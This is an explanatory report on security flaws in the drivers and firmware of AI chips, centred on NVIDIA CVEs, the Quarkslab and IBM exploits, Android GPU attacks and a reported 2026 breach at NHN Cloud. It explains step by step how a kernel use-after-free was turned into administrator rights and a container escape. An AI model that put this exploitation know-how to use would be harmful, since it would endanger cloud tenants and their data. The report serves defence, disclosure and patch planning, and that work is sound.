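# Security risks in the drivers, development kits and vendor interfaces of AI chips

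## The software between an AI program and its chip

AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do many calculations at once. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), originally designed to draw images. Others are NPUs (neural processing units) and the signal processors in phones. An accelerator cannot start work by itself, so a program on the computer's main processor, the CPU, must send it data and instructions through software from the chip's maker. That software includes the drivers that operate the chip, the libraries and compilers of a software development kit (SDK), and, in data centres, tools for sharing and monitoring many chips.

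A mistake in any part of this software can let someone read data or control a machine without permission. It is unclear whether the software creates risks that ordinary software does not, or just contains ordinary mistakes in a less familiar place. Most of the public evidence concerns NVIDIA, whose programming platform for its GPUs is CUDA. *From Python to Silicon* (O'Connor, 2026) explains that other makers have their own equivalents, such as AMD's ROCm. Far fewer researchers have published attacks on those platforms.

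### Privileges, containers and tenants

A CPU runs code in one of two modes. In user mode, a program can access only its own memory and must go through the operating system for everything else. In kernel mode, code can access all of the machine's memory and every device. The operating system's core, the kernel, runs in kernel mode, and so do most drivers. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. One of these, ioctl, carries device-specific commands, which each driver defines for itself. An attacker who exploits a mistake in kernel code may gain more rights than they were granted, which is called privilege escalation.

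Cloud companies often put several customers, called tenants, on the same hardware. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but all the containers on a server share the kernel of the host (the physical machine and its operating system). A flaw in that kernel can therefore break the isolation of every container on the server. Getting out of a container, by this or any other means, is called a container escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor separates it from its neighbours. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor.

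Publicly known flaws carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score rises with the damage a flaw permits and with how easily an attacker can use it. All else equal, a flaw that requires an account on the machine scores lower than one that works over the internet. The lower score is a bit misleading for rented AI servers, because customers rent them to run their own code on the same machine as the driver.

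### One multiplication, layer by layer

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers, in PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing AI models. Running a language model consists largely of such multiplications. On an NVIDIA GPU, the request passes through these layers:

| Layer | Who writes it | Source code | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (PyTorch) | Open-source project | Open | Ordinary program |
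| Maths library (cuBLAS) | NVIDIA | Closed | Ordinary program |
| CUDA runtime | NVIDIA | Closed | Ordinary program |
| User-mode driver | NVIDIA | Closed | Ordinary program |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA | Open, with a closed version for some older chips | Kernel mode on the host |
| Firmware on the GPU | NVIDIA | Closed | Control of the GPU |
| GPU hardware | NVIDIA | Partly documented | Enforces limits on memory access |

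Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) reports that one line of Python can trigger more than 20 intermediate function calls in C++, a lower-level language, before the computation starts. PyTorch uses these calls to choose an implementation that suits the hardware and the type of number. For 16-bit numbers, it passes multiplication to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, according to *CUDA-L2* (2025), a paper on generating faster multiplication code.

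cuBLAS holds ready-made GPU programs for linear algebra and picks one to fit the matrices. (NVIDIA calls such programs "kernels", which have nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.) To run the program it has picked, cuBLAS calls the CUDA runtime. The blog post *PyTorch model(x) to GPU* describes the runtime's job as turning requests like "reserve this much memory" or "start this program" into lower-level driver calls.

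NVIDIA's driver has a user-mode part and a kernel part. The user-mode part is a library that runs inside the program's own process and handles most requests. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) records what this library sends to the chip. The library translates each CUDA call into hardware commands and calls the kernel driver only for operations that need the operating system's privileges, such as mapping memory.

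Those requests cross into kernel mode as ioctls. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* traces a small program that adds two lists of numbers, and counts about nine hundred ioctls. Quarkslab, a security company, found that most of the driver's ioctls are open to unprivileged users. NVIDIA intends them for its own closed libraries, but anyone can use the header files it publishes with the driver to make the same calls directly, in any order and with any contents. So the kernel driver has to treat every ioctl as possibly hostile.

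The kernel driver also sets up the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the driver reserves memory for each process and builds its page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations on the chip. A GPU program can reach only the locations listed in its page tables, and this limit is the main protection for one user's model and data against other users' programs. NVIDIA began publishing the kernel driver's source code in 2022. It now installs the open version by default, and its Blackwell and later chips work only with that version.

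Once the memory is ready, the kernel driver drops out of routine work. Yan and colleagues describe the rest:

1. The user-mode driver writes its commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry to a ring-shaped queue, giving the buffer's address and length.
3. It writes the queue's identifier to a "doorbell", a hardware register that tells the GPU there is something new to do.
4. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to its computing or copying circuits.

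None of these steps involves a system call. The kernel driver has already mapped the doorbell into the program's address space, so the program can ring it without entering the kernel. NVIDIA does this because switching between user and kernel mode takes time. As a result, no privileged software on the CPU inspects each batch of commands before it runs. Isolation depends on the driver having set up the page tables correctly and on the hardware enforcing them.

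The GPU also has small management processors that run firmware. The most important is the GPU System Processor, or GSP. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that it takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU, and that chips from the Turing generation onwards use it by default. On the more recent Hopper generation, another processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the firmware before it starts, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). This check makes it hard for anyone else to substitute firmware, but it does not detect bugs in NVIDIA's own version. The firmware is closed-source, so when NVIDIA published the kernel driver's source code, the code for the tasks that had moved to the GSP remained private.

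Finally, the cores multiply the matrices by running the cuBLAS program. This program runs with the lowest privilege on the chip, and the GPU's memory management unit translates its addresses through the page tables. When the commands finish, the GPU writes a preset value to a preset location in memory, which signals to the waiting program that the result is ready.

### Software beside the path

Some software on an AI server does none of the multiplication but is still part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can send input to a system. Container tools are one example. A container normally can't access the host's devices, so these tools make the GPU's device files and driver libraries available inside it. *GPU Support*, from the documentation for the container sandbox gVisor, describes NVIDIA's container runtime as a thin layer that passes its commands to an ordinary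 container runtime. NVIDIA's runtime works on the host, outside the container, so a mistake there can affect the whole machine.

Serving software loads a model and answers requests for it over a network. An attacker may therefore be able to reach it without the account on the server that they would need to call an ioctl. Monitoring tools report the chips' condition. NVIDIA's basic tool is a command-line program, nvidia-smi, and data centres add agents that collect readings from many machines. Servers also tend to have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. Gu and colleagues count it among the interfaces through which someone in control of a host could interfere with a GPU.

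### How AI risk taxonomies classify these flaws

Taxonomies of AI risk do not settle whether chip software should be treated as a separate risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. One of the 24 risks covers exploitable vulnerabilities in "AI systems, software development toolchains, and hardware" that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour. The definition comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a synthesis of 74 earlier frameworks. It includes both driver flaws and attacks on the model itself, so the ratings do not show how much chip software in particular worries the experts.

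Other classifications differ. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) places weaknesses in AI infrastructure under conventional cybersecurity. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) has a separate heading for toolchains, which it divides into software development tools, hardware platforms and external tools. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) has no entry for vendor drivers or SDKs in its cybersecurity section. The closest entry is an AI system escaping its sandbox through a vulnerability in the underlying hardware.

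### Reasons to treat the software as distinct

The most obvious risk is that a kernel driver has full control of the machine but takes requests from programs that have almost none. This problem is serious, but it is old and not specific to AI. *Glider* (2014) already called device drivers the main source of bugs in operating systems, because they are large, change quickly and come from third parties. It also showed that some of the exposure is a design choice. Running driver code as a library within each application cut the attack surface by about 84% for an AMD Radeon GPU and 90% for an Intel one, without reducing performance. Those were graphics chips from over a decade ago, so the figures do not carry over to today's AI accelerators, though the principle might.

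Closed code and thin documentation make this software hard to check for security flaws. Gu and colleagues wanted to check the security of NVIDIA's confidential computing, a mode meant to protect data even from the server's owner, but first had to work out how it operates from patents, talks and intercepted messages between components. A conference talk and NVIDIA's patents differed on which of the GPU's processors handles one security task. To see which commands the user-mode driver sends, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel driver and set a hardware trap on the doorbell, the register the driver writes to when it has new work for the GPU.

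Publishing driver code doesn't fully fix this. Quarkslab's researchers looked for flaws in the published code, and Lin and colleagues modified the open driver to find out where page tables sit in memory. Access to the code helped the people who reported problems to NVIDIA, and it would help a malicious attacker in the same way. Closed code certainly makes outsiders more dependent on the vendor, because they can't easily repair a library without its source.

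The risk most specific to accelerators comes from memory. CPUs have a well-established hierarchy of privilege levels. Lin and colleagues point out that GPUs instead divide control between closed user-level code, a driver on the CPU and microcontrollers on the chip. The page tables that separate users sit in the GPU's own memory, where they can end up close to users' data. The chip can also read and write parts of the host's memory directly. A unit called the IOMMU limits which parts, but it has to leave open the memory that the driver and the GPU share to communicate. If the driver doesn't check what the GPU writes there, an attacker who controls the GPU may be able to take control of the host.

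The security of this software matters more when users share a chip. Programs can take turns on a GPU, and NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets different users' programs run on it at the same time. Tenants have shared CPUs for decades, but the operating system or hypervisor does most of the work of separating them there, whereas much of that work on a GPU falls to the chip maker's driver, firmware and hardware. An operator who distrusts the maker's isolation can give each customer a whole GPU, which costs more.

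*Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) warns that reliance on proprietary hardware brings lock-in and supply-chain vulnerabilities. With NVIDIA, lock-in applies to individual software layers as well as to the chip. Linux has a community-written driver for NVIDIA GPUs, nouveau, but a reply in NVIDIA's forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* says that NVIDIA's closed user-space software cannot currently run on it. An operator who wants CUDA therefore can't switch to someone else's kernel driver. A flaw in NVIDIA's software may affect many AI systems at once, though NVIDIA can protect them all with a single fix if operators install it.

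Installing a driver fix is complicated because the software layers depend on each other's exact versions. The user-space drivers must have the same version number as the kernel driver, according to heise online's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on*. gVisor's developers say that NVIDIA doesn't guarantee a stable interface between the two, so the meaning of an ioctl can change from one release to the next. Their sandbox needs separate rules for each driver version and supports only selected versions. An operator replacing one faulty kernel module must also update the matching libraries, stop the programs using the GPU, and check that any sandbox in use supports the new version.

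### The case that these are ordinary bugs

Security flaws in AI software are often familiar ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the risks in AI serving and workflow software as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence": servers without a password, publicly exposed configuration files and compromised libraries. The new element, according to the paper, is the amount of unmonitored software with these problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classified the security issues that developers report in AI projects. It recorded 945 occurrences of system and software issues, including 229 of code execution and 162 involving memory and other resources, and likened problems in code and dependencies to those in traditional software security.

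Both works mainly cover software above the driver, so they are only indirect evidence about drivers and firmware. But the mistakes in lower layers seem familiar too. The two flaws Quarkslab reported in NVIDIA's kernel driver were the use of a null pointer and the use of memory after its release, both mistakes that C programmers have made for decades. *CuFuzz* (2026), which tests CUDA programs by feeding them altered inputs, found writes beyond the end of a memory area in several GPU programs, including one for matrix multiplication. The remedies are also well established: checking inputs, testing with hostile data, moving code out of the kernel and installing updates.

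This seems right about mechanisms, since a missing check is the same mistake in a GPU driver as in a printer driver. But the usual remedies may not work equally well, and this is the main disagreement between the two views. If updates, containers and virtual machines protect against driver flaws as reliably as they protect against flaws in a web server, a separate category adds little. The case for one requires flaws that come from the chip's design, get through a defence that holds for other software, or cannot be patched by operators in the normal way. gVisor's developers acknowledge a weakness of the second kind. Their sandbox blocks programs from most of the host's kernel, but it has to pass the GPU ioctls it supports straight to NVIDIA's driver, so a program inside the sandbox can still reach a flaw in how the driver handles them.

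## Flaws in the kernel driver

A sandbox that blocked every GPU ioctl would be safe from these flaws but would make the GPU unusable, because programs need ioctls to reserve memory and set up their command queues. Linux represents each GPU as a device file, which a program opens to send ioctls. By default, NVIDIA's driver lets every account on the machine open these files, so that people can train models or edit video without administrator rights.

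The kernel can't reserve these calls for NVIDIA's libraries. The libraries run inside the program's process, with the same identity and permissions, so the driver can't distinguish CUDA's calls from those made by an attacker's code. Even without NVIDIA's published header files, an attacker could learn a lot about the calls by recording what the libraries send.

CUDA may always do things in a certain order, or never combine two particular options, but a hostile program doesn't have to follow those patterns. Bugs that appear only outside them can remain for years because normal use never reaches them.

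A check recently added to NVIDIA's closed Windows driver is useful for rejecting malformed requests early, but it doesn't prove who sent a request. *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190*, by the security company LevelBlue, compares two builds of the driver from spring 2026. In the newer build, 14 functions that handle ioctls first check for a fixed value in the request. LevelBlue describes this value as authenticating requests from NVIDIA's user-mode software. That seems too generous, because the value is the same for everyone and sits in the driver file, where LevelBlue's researcher read it, so an attacker can include it too.

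### Quarkslab's two bugs

Quarkslab found two bugs by manually probing the parts of NVIDIA's open Linux driver that allocate and manage memory. Together, the bugs let an ordinary program take over the machine.

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. A null pointer holds no valid address, and using it to access memory causes an error called a null-pointer dereference. When this happens in kernel mode, Linux usually responds with an "oops", in which it logs the error, kills the thread (the sequence of instructions) that caused it, and tries to keep the rest of the system running.

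The null-pointer bug, which Quarkslab lists as CVE-2025-23300, is in the module for unified virtual memory, a feature that lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses for the same data. One of the module's ioctls takes memory that a program has reserved through the main driver and maps it into unified virtual memory. The driver's record of a reservation normally points to a GPU, but the driver also allows reservations that belong to no GPU, and their records hold a null pointer. The code used the pointer without checking it. On its own, this lets a user crash part of the driver.

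The other bug, CVE-2025-23280, is in how the driver tracks its own work. At the start of many operations, the driver creates a record of the current thread and adds it to a global lookup tree, then removes it when the operation ends. The record is stored on the thread's kernel stack, a small area of scratch memory. If the thread dies before the operation ends, modern versions of Linux free its stack, but the tree still holds the record's old address.

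Programmers call such an address a dangling pointer and the mistake of following it a use-after-free. This mistake is dangerous because the kernel may have reused the memory. If an attacker controls the new contents, the driver will treat the attacker's data as its own record.

The null-pointer bug kills a thread after the driver has added the thread's record to a tree and before it has removed it, which leaves the tree with a pointer to the thread's freed stack. The next time a program opens the GPU's device file, the driver searches the tree and follows that pointer. Quarkslab got the kernel to reuse the freed stack for a buffer that its test program could write to. The program filled the buffer with forged records, which made the driver write to a kernel address chosen by the program when it rearranged the tree. Quarkslab used this write to gain the ability to read and write kernel memory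 at will, and then gave its own process administrator rights.

Linux's defences against this kind of attack weren't enough to stop it. Linux shifts the contents of the kernel stack by a random amount at each system call, which made the exploit harder to write. It also loads the kernel at a random address, but there were few enough possible addresses for the program to test them all.

Quarkslab ran the exploit on a ThinkPad P14s laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, Ubuntu 24.04 and version 570.86.15 of the driver, from Ubuntu's server package. A server might run the same driver, but the exploit used the laptop's webcam to get the kind of memory buffers it needed, and a data-centre server is unlikely to have a webcam. The exploit also depends on precise timing, and Quarkslab expects it to fail in most cases on a machine under constant heavy load.

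An attacker who wants to stay hidden has another problem. The thread that dies is holding locks, which stop other threads from changing the same data, and nothing releases them, so most later calls to the driver hang. On a busy AI server, this would probably stall other customers' GPU jobs, and someone would notice. Quarkslab thinks an attacker with control of kernel memory could release the locks by hand, but hasn't tried it.

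These limits apply to this exploit more than to the bugs. A different exploit would need another way to control the freed memory, and someone attacking a specific type of server could look for one. Servers may therefore still be vulnerable, though nobody has publicly shown that these two bugs work against one.

### An incomplete repair

NVIDIA fixed both bugs in October 2025. For the null-pointer bug, it added a check that skips any step requiring a GPU when the memory doesn't belong to one. For the dangling pointer, it added a way to keep the thread's record on the heap, where memory stays reserved until the code releases it. If the thread terminates early, the record stays on the heap, and the kernel can't reuse its memory for anything else.

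Quarkslab noticed that NVIDIA seemed to use the safer method only in the function where Quarkslab's test had crashed. Other functions still put the record on the stack, so they may have the same weakness if a thread dies while running them, though Quarkslab hasn't tested this. While preparing the fix, NVIDIA had told Quarkslab that repairing the null-pointer bug would make the dangling pointer unreachable.

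NVIDIA is right about the route Quarkslab used, but the remaining functions are safe only as long as nobody finds another way to crash them partway through. Such crashes aren't rare. *NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2025), the server maker Eviden's restatement of the October bulletin, lists three null-pointer errors. It isn't public whether either of the other two could leave a dangling pointer.

The severity scores don't reflect this connection because CVSS rates each flaw separately. Eviden lists the null-pointer bug at 5.5, with denial of service as its only consequence, and the use-after-free at 7.0. A score of 5.5 is fair for a bug that only crashes a driver, but an operator who sorts updates by score could easily put off the fix, even though the crash was the first step in taking over the machine.

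NVIDIA took 113 days to fix the bugs after Quarkslab reported them on 18 June 2025. In July NVIDIA said it couldn't reproduce them, and Quarkslab sent more details and a smaller test program. In August NVIDIA said the fixes would be ready by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to wait until then. Quarkslab refused because researchers customarily give a vendor about 90 days, but it offered a 30-day extension. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, two weeks before the extended deadline and about three months earlier than it had planned, probably because of the deadline.

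Operators also had little time to patch. Quarkslab published its explanation and the full exploit code on 14 October, five days after the update. Eviden's advisory with a fixed driver package for its own servers is dated 13 January 2026 and lists no workaround or other mitigation. A customer who waited for that package would have run a vulnerable driver for three months while a working exploit was public.

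### CUDA de Grâce

An exploit for a different flaw in NVIDIA's driver, a double free caused by a race condition, did work against a commercial cloud. Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025), of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team, presented it in *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the Hexacon security conference.

A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on the order in which two threads act. A double free is a bug in which a program releases the same memory twice. The two often occur together, as when two threads each see that an object is still in use and each then releases it. The kernel may later give that memory to two owners at once, so writing to one object changes the other. If an attacker controls one of the objects, the result is much like a use-after-free.

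A published summary of the talk describes an attack on a live AI environment in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in which Palmiotti and Lovejoy escaped from a container and took control of the host. The driver is a good target for such an escape because programs in a GPU container can call the host's driver directly, through device files inside the container. A container's isolation depends largely on records in the host's kernel, such as which files a process can see and which user it runs as, and someone who can write to kernel memory can change those records. This kind of escape doesn't require the operator to have misconfigured anything.

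According to the summary, the exploit enables attacks on other tenants of "serverless" machines. On these services, the provider chooses where each job runs and may place several customers' jobs on one host. Control of the host exposes the other customers' models and the data users send to those models. The summary doesn't report that the researchers accessed another customer's data. The risk to other clouds depends on whether anything else, such as a virtual machine, separates the customers.

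Secondary accounts give different CVE numbers for the talk, and the summary gives none. NVIDIA's list of who reported each flaw credits the pair with three. The table combines that list with the types and scores in the advisories. It also includes Quarkslab's bugs, whose CVE numbers are inconsistent too.

| CVE | Type of mistake | CVSS | Credited by NVIDIA to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23282 | Double free | 7.0 | Lovejoy and Palmiotti |
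| CVE-2025-23332 | Null-pointer dereference | 5.0 | Lovejoy and Palmiotti |
| CVE-2025-33219 | Integer overflow | 7.8 | Lovejoy and Palmiotti |
| CVE-2025-23280 | Use-after-free | 7.0 | Robin Bastide, Quarkslab |
| CVE-2025-23330 | Null-pointer dereference | 5.5 | Robin Bastide, Quarkslab |
| CVE-2025-23300 | Null-pointer dereference | 5.5 | Nobody |

The talk's flaw is almost certainly CVE-2025-23282. It is the only double free of the three, and Eviden's description of it mentions a race condition. Quarkslab's article identifies its null-pointer bug as CVE-2025-23300, but NVIDIA's list credits Quarkslab with CVE-2025-23330. Eviden describes CVE-2025-23300 as a crash that a user causes by "allocating a specific memory resource", which fits the bug well. The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA mixed up the credits. The discrepancy doesn't affect anyone who installs the whole update, but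 it could mislead someone who checks for one CVE number at a time.

In CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025), a public record of the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as "total" but lists no exploitation and says an attack can't be automated. The record also lists NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, the host software that divides a GPU among virtual machines, as affected. This means the host software contains the flaw, but it doesn't establish that a program inside a virtual machine can trigger it there.

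Lovejoy and Palmiotti's third flaw became public in January 2026. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) describes it as an integer overflow in the Linux driver, in which a calculation gives a number too large for the space set aside for it and the stored value wraps around to a different number. If the driver then uses that value as the size of a buffer, it may reserve too little memory and write past the end. The flaw was in four branches of the driver that NVIDIA maintains in parallel. The same update fixed a use-after-free and another integer overflow in the Windows driver, so these mistakes aren't limited to the open Linux code. NVIDIA said it knew of no attacks using any of these flaws.

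Neither Quarkslab nor the IBM team tested drivers from AMD, Intel or the makers of specialised AI chips. Those drivers also take requests from ordinary programs, so they could contain the same kinds of mistake, though how common such mistakes are is unknown.

### Attacks on phones

Apart from the reported intrusion at the Korean provider NHN Cloud, the clearest evidence of criminals or spies using such flaws comes from phones. According to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs*, most exploits against Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. They mainly attack the point where the user-mode driver passes requests to the kernel driver, the same boundary that Quarkslab attacked. Android blocks apps from accessing most drivers, but nearly every app needs the GPU to draw its screen, so a malicious or compromised app can usually reach the GPU driver.

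Attackers appear to have exploited three flaws affecting the two most common families of phone GPU, Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali. In June 2025, Qualcomm said that Google's threat analysts had signs of limited, targeted attacks using CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-27038. This wording usually refers to spying on selected people. In June 2024, Arm said it had reports of attackers exploiting CVE-2024-4610.

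The Mali flaw is a use-after-free in the kernel driver. An unprivileged program could make the driver mishandle GPU memory and then access memory that the driver had already freed. Arm fixed the flaw in a November 2022 driver release, a year and a half before the announcement. Phones still running older versions remained exposed, and their makers had no public warning that this update was urgent.

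CVE-2025-27038 is also a use-after-free. Qualcomm described it as memory corruption while Chrome draws graphics with Adreno drivers, but did not say whether the mistake was in the kernel part. Qualcomm classed the more unusual CVE-2025-21479 as incorrect authorisation. A certain sequence of commands made the GPU carry out an operation that the program had no right to request, which corrupted memory. A driver that handles every ioctl correctly may still be exposed to a flaw like this, because the harmful part is in the commands for the GPU.

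Phone makers received Qualcomm's fixes in May 2025, but Google didn't include these two in its monthly Android update until August. The chip maker, Google and the phone maker each have to act before a fix reaches a user. Fixes for servers pass through fewer companies, and the operator can often install NVIDIA's driver directly.

The phone cases make attacks on servers more plausible, since capable attackers already know how to find and use this kind of flaw. But they don't show how often servers are attacked, because a spy can send a malicious link to one person's phone, while someone attacking a cloud has to get a job onto the right machine and keep other activity from disturbing the exploit. Few server attacks have been reported, but that isn't very reassuring, because an attacker with full control of a kernel can delete logs and switch off monitoring tools.

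### Limiting the calls an app can make

Google responded by making part of the driver unreachable. Its security team and Arm reviewed the Mali driver, which runs on about 45% of Android devices, and sorted its ioctls into groups. Apps need some for normal operation, and developers use others to measure performance. The rest are for driver development or are old calls that the current user-mode driver no longer makes.

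Android enforces the limits with SELinux, a part of Linux that labels programs and files and applies rules about which programs may use which files. The rules can cover individual ioctl numbers as well as the whole device file. The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* documents the filter, which Google added in an update to Android 16. Ordinary apps can make the calls they need. Performance calls work only from the developer's command line or from apps marked as debuggable, and the filter blocks obsolete and driver-development calls.

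Google introduced the limits gradually because a wrongly blocked call could break an app. It began with a few system apps and a rule that recorded forbidden calls without stopping them. After checking the records, it applied the limits to all apps by default and allowed exceptions for developers.

Filtering ioctls also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. A bug in a blocked ioctl can't harm a phone even if the maker never repairs it. A similar filter in NVIDIA's driver might not have stopped Quarkslab, though, because the ioctl in the null-pointer bug is part of ordinary memory management, and CUDA programs may need it.

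The filter has other limits. It applies only to apps built for a certain version of Android or later, so that older apps keep working. The developer of a malicious app could avoid the filter by targeting an older version, unless the app store or the phone rejects old targets. The filter also checks only the ioctl's number, not the commands an app sends to the GPU through it, so it would do little against CVE-2025-21479 or any flaw that an attacker can reach through normal drawing. Each phone maker also has to supply the lists for its own driver. The Android Open Source Project names only Google's Pixel 6 to 9 as having the Mali version.

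Applying the method to NVIDIA's servers would take more work. Much of NVIDIA's interface goes through a few general ioctls that carry the actual command in a block of data, so a rule based on ioctl numbers alone can't separate harmless commands from risky ones. gVisor's rules do check more than the ioctl number, but its developers had to compile them themselves. Arm publishes an official classification of its ioctls and has promised to update it with future releases. A similar list from NVIDIA would give operators a starting point for their own rules.

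### Whether open source helped

People have found serious flaws in NVIDIA's Linux kernel driver since the company published its source code. That alone doesn't show that publication made the driver less safe, because the flaws may have existed before then and more people are now looking for them.

Access to the driver's source code gives attackers some help. Quarkslab learned the layout of the driver's tree and the exact code that rearranges it from the source, and used both in its exploit. An attacker could learn the same from the compiled driver, but it would take longer.

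LevelBlue's study of the Windows driver shows that an attacker can use an update to find the flaws it repairs, even if the source code isn't public. Without the source, LevelBlue used a tool that matches up the functions in two compiled versions and highlights those that have changed. It then examined 35 of them closely and counted 19 security fixes. The changes pointed to missing checks in the older version, an object that a program could use before it was ready, and a lock that the driver failed to release after an error. LevelBlue didn't build a working exploit, and matching each change to a particular CVE involved some guesswork. Its warning about AI clusters also goes a bit far, because most of them run Linux.

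Quarkslab's check of NVIDIA's repair is the best example of how open code helps defenders. Because the driver's code was open, Quarkslab could see that the safer way of storing thread records appeared in only one function, and could tell the public which functions might still be at risk. With a closed driver, an operator would have had only the bulletin's statement that the flaw was fixed.

The source of the Mali and Adreno kernel drivers used in phones is also public, but attackers still exploited Mali's driver. Publishing source code gives outsiders a chance to find flaws before attackers do, but someone has to look for them, and the fix still has to reach the device. NVIDIA's firmware and user-mode libraries are closed, so outsiders still have to study them much as LevelBlue did.

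Publishing driver source code has probably helped both attackers and defenders, but defenders somewhat more. Skilled attackers can manage without the source, while operators who want to confirm a repair usually can't spare weeks to reverse-engineer a compiled driver. Defenders can easily lose this advantage if they are slow to install fixes, because attackers can learn from a published fix where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

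## The breach at NHN Cloud and the patching of GPU servers

In late November 2026, attackers appear to have used flaws in NVIDIA's driver against NHN Cloud, a commercial AI cloud provider that runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. On 6 December, NHN Cloud told customers in a notice that outsiders had entered its cloud service and installed malware. Almost all public information about the attack comes from that notice.

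NHN Cloud, a subsidiary of the internet company NHN, has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, the online shop Coupang and government bodies. Its Gwangju centre has operated since October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). The centre added NVIDIA B300 GPUs in August 2026. These are Blackwell chips, so they run the open version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, but NHN Cloud hasn't said which machines the attackers entered first.

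The Korean newspaper Herald Business quoted the notice the day after it appeared. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) reports that the first intrusion attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into a container in Gwangju. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual machines, running on a compromised hypervisor, had communicated with outside systems. English-language reports disagree on whether the attacker used one driver flaw or several, perhaps because the Korean word for "vulnerability" can be singular or plural.

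NHN Cloud is still working out when the attacker got in, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. The company confirmed the breach on 5 December, so the attacker may have been inside for up to six days. On 4 December, someone flooded NHN Cloud's Pyeongchon region with traffic, which disrupted customers' access to their control panels. Attackers sometimes use such floods as a distraction, but NHN Cloud hasn't linked the two events.

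### From the container to the hypervisor

NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. This is the most important missing detail, because a flaw in the kernel driver wouldn't necessarily give an attacker access to them. If the container ran inside a virtual machine, control of its kernel would give the attacker only that virtual machine. If it ran directly on a physical host that also served as a hypervisor, a single exploit could have been enough.

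The attacker may have used another NVIDIA flaw to escape a virtual machine. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host, has had flaws of this kind. Underhill describes one from January 2026, CVE-2025-33220, that could let a malicious virtual machine take over the hypervisor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025), a public vulnerability record, describes an older one that could let a virtual machine make the manager write past the end of a buffer. That record lists no known exploitation, and NHN Cloud hasn't mentioned either flaw.

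Alternatively, the attacker may never have needed to break out of a virtual machine. NHN Cloud says it switched off the interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights that might have leaked. Cloud companies use management tools to send commands to many hosts at once. An attacker who stole a password or key from the first machine could perhaps have used the tool to log in to the hypervisors. This is speculation, but it fits NHN Cloud's response at least as well as a second exploit does. The attacker could equally have reached the hypervisors first and found the tool's credentials there.

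It is also unclear how the attackers got in. A kernel driver doesn't accept connections from the internet, so an attacker must already be running a program on the machine to exploit it. The attackers might have rented a container as a customer, stolen someone's account or broken into an application that a customer was running. Antipov (2026) writes in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that they entered the data centre's "container environment", which could mean that they started in one container and used the driver to reach others.

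NHN Cloud has examined the machines, so its claim that a driver flaw played a part is probably right. But a cloud company would be more comfortable blaming a supplier's software than its own passwords or late updates, and outsiders can't check the claim without more detail. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* lists the details still missing on 7 December: the CVE number, the driver version, the privileges the attacker needed, the type of malware and the number of affected customers. NHN Cloud says it has installed security patches since the breach, but not which ones.

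It therefore isn't known whether a fix existed when the attack began. NVIDIA had released a large driver update on 30 September, 60 days before the first logged attempt. If that update repaired the flaw, NHN Cloud could have prevented this part of the attack by installing it. If the flaw was new, even a provider that installed every update promptly would have been vulnerable and would have needed some other barrier between its customers.

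### The data leak

NHN Cloud said at first that it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Faisal, however, writes that the company admitted the content of services on customers' machines had been exposed. The Herald Business article of the same day mentions only the outside communication, so Faisal may have read too much into the notice. But ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud was also sending affected customers separate notices about data leaks.

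Two days later, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) reported that the breach had led to a large leak of personal data at NHN Payco, a mobile payment company that belongs to the same group as NHN Cloud and is one of its customers. Early reports that nobody had confirmed a leak are therefore out of date.

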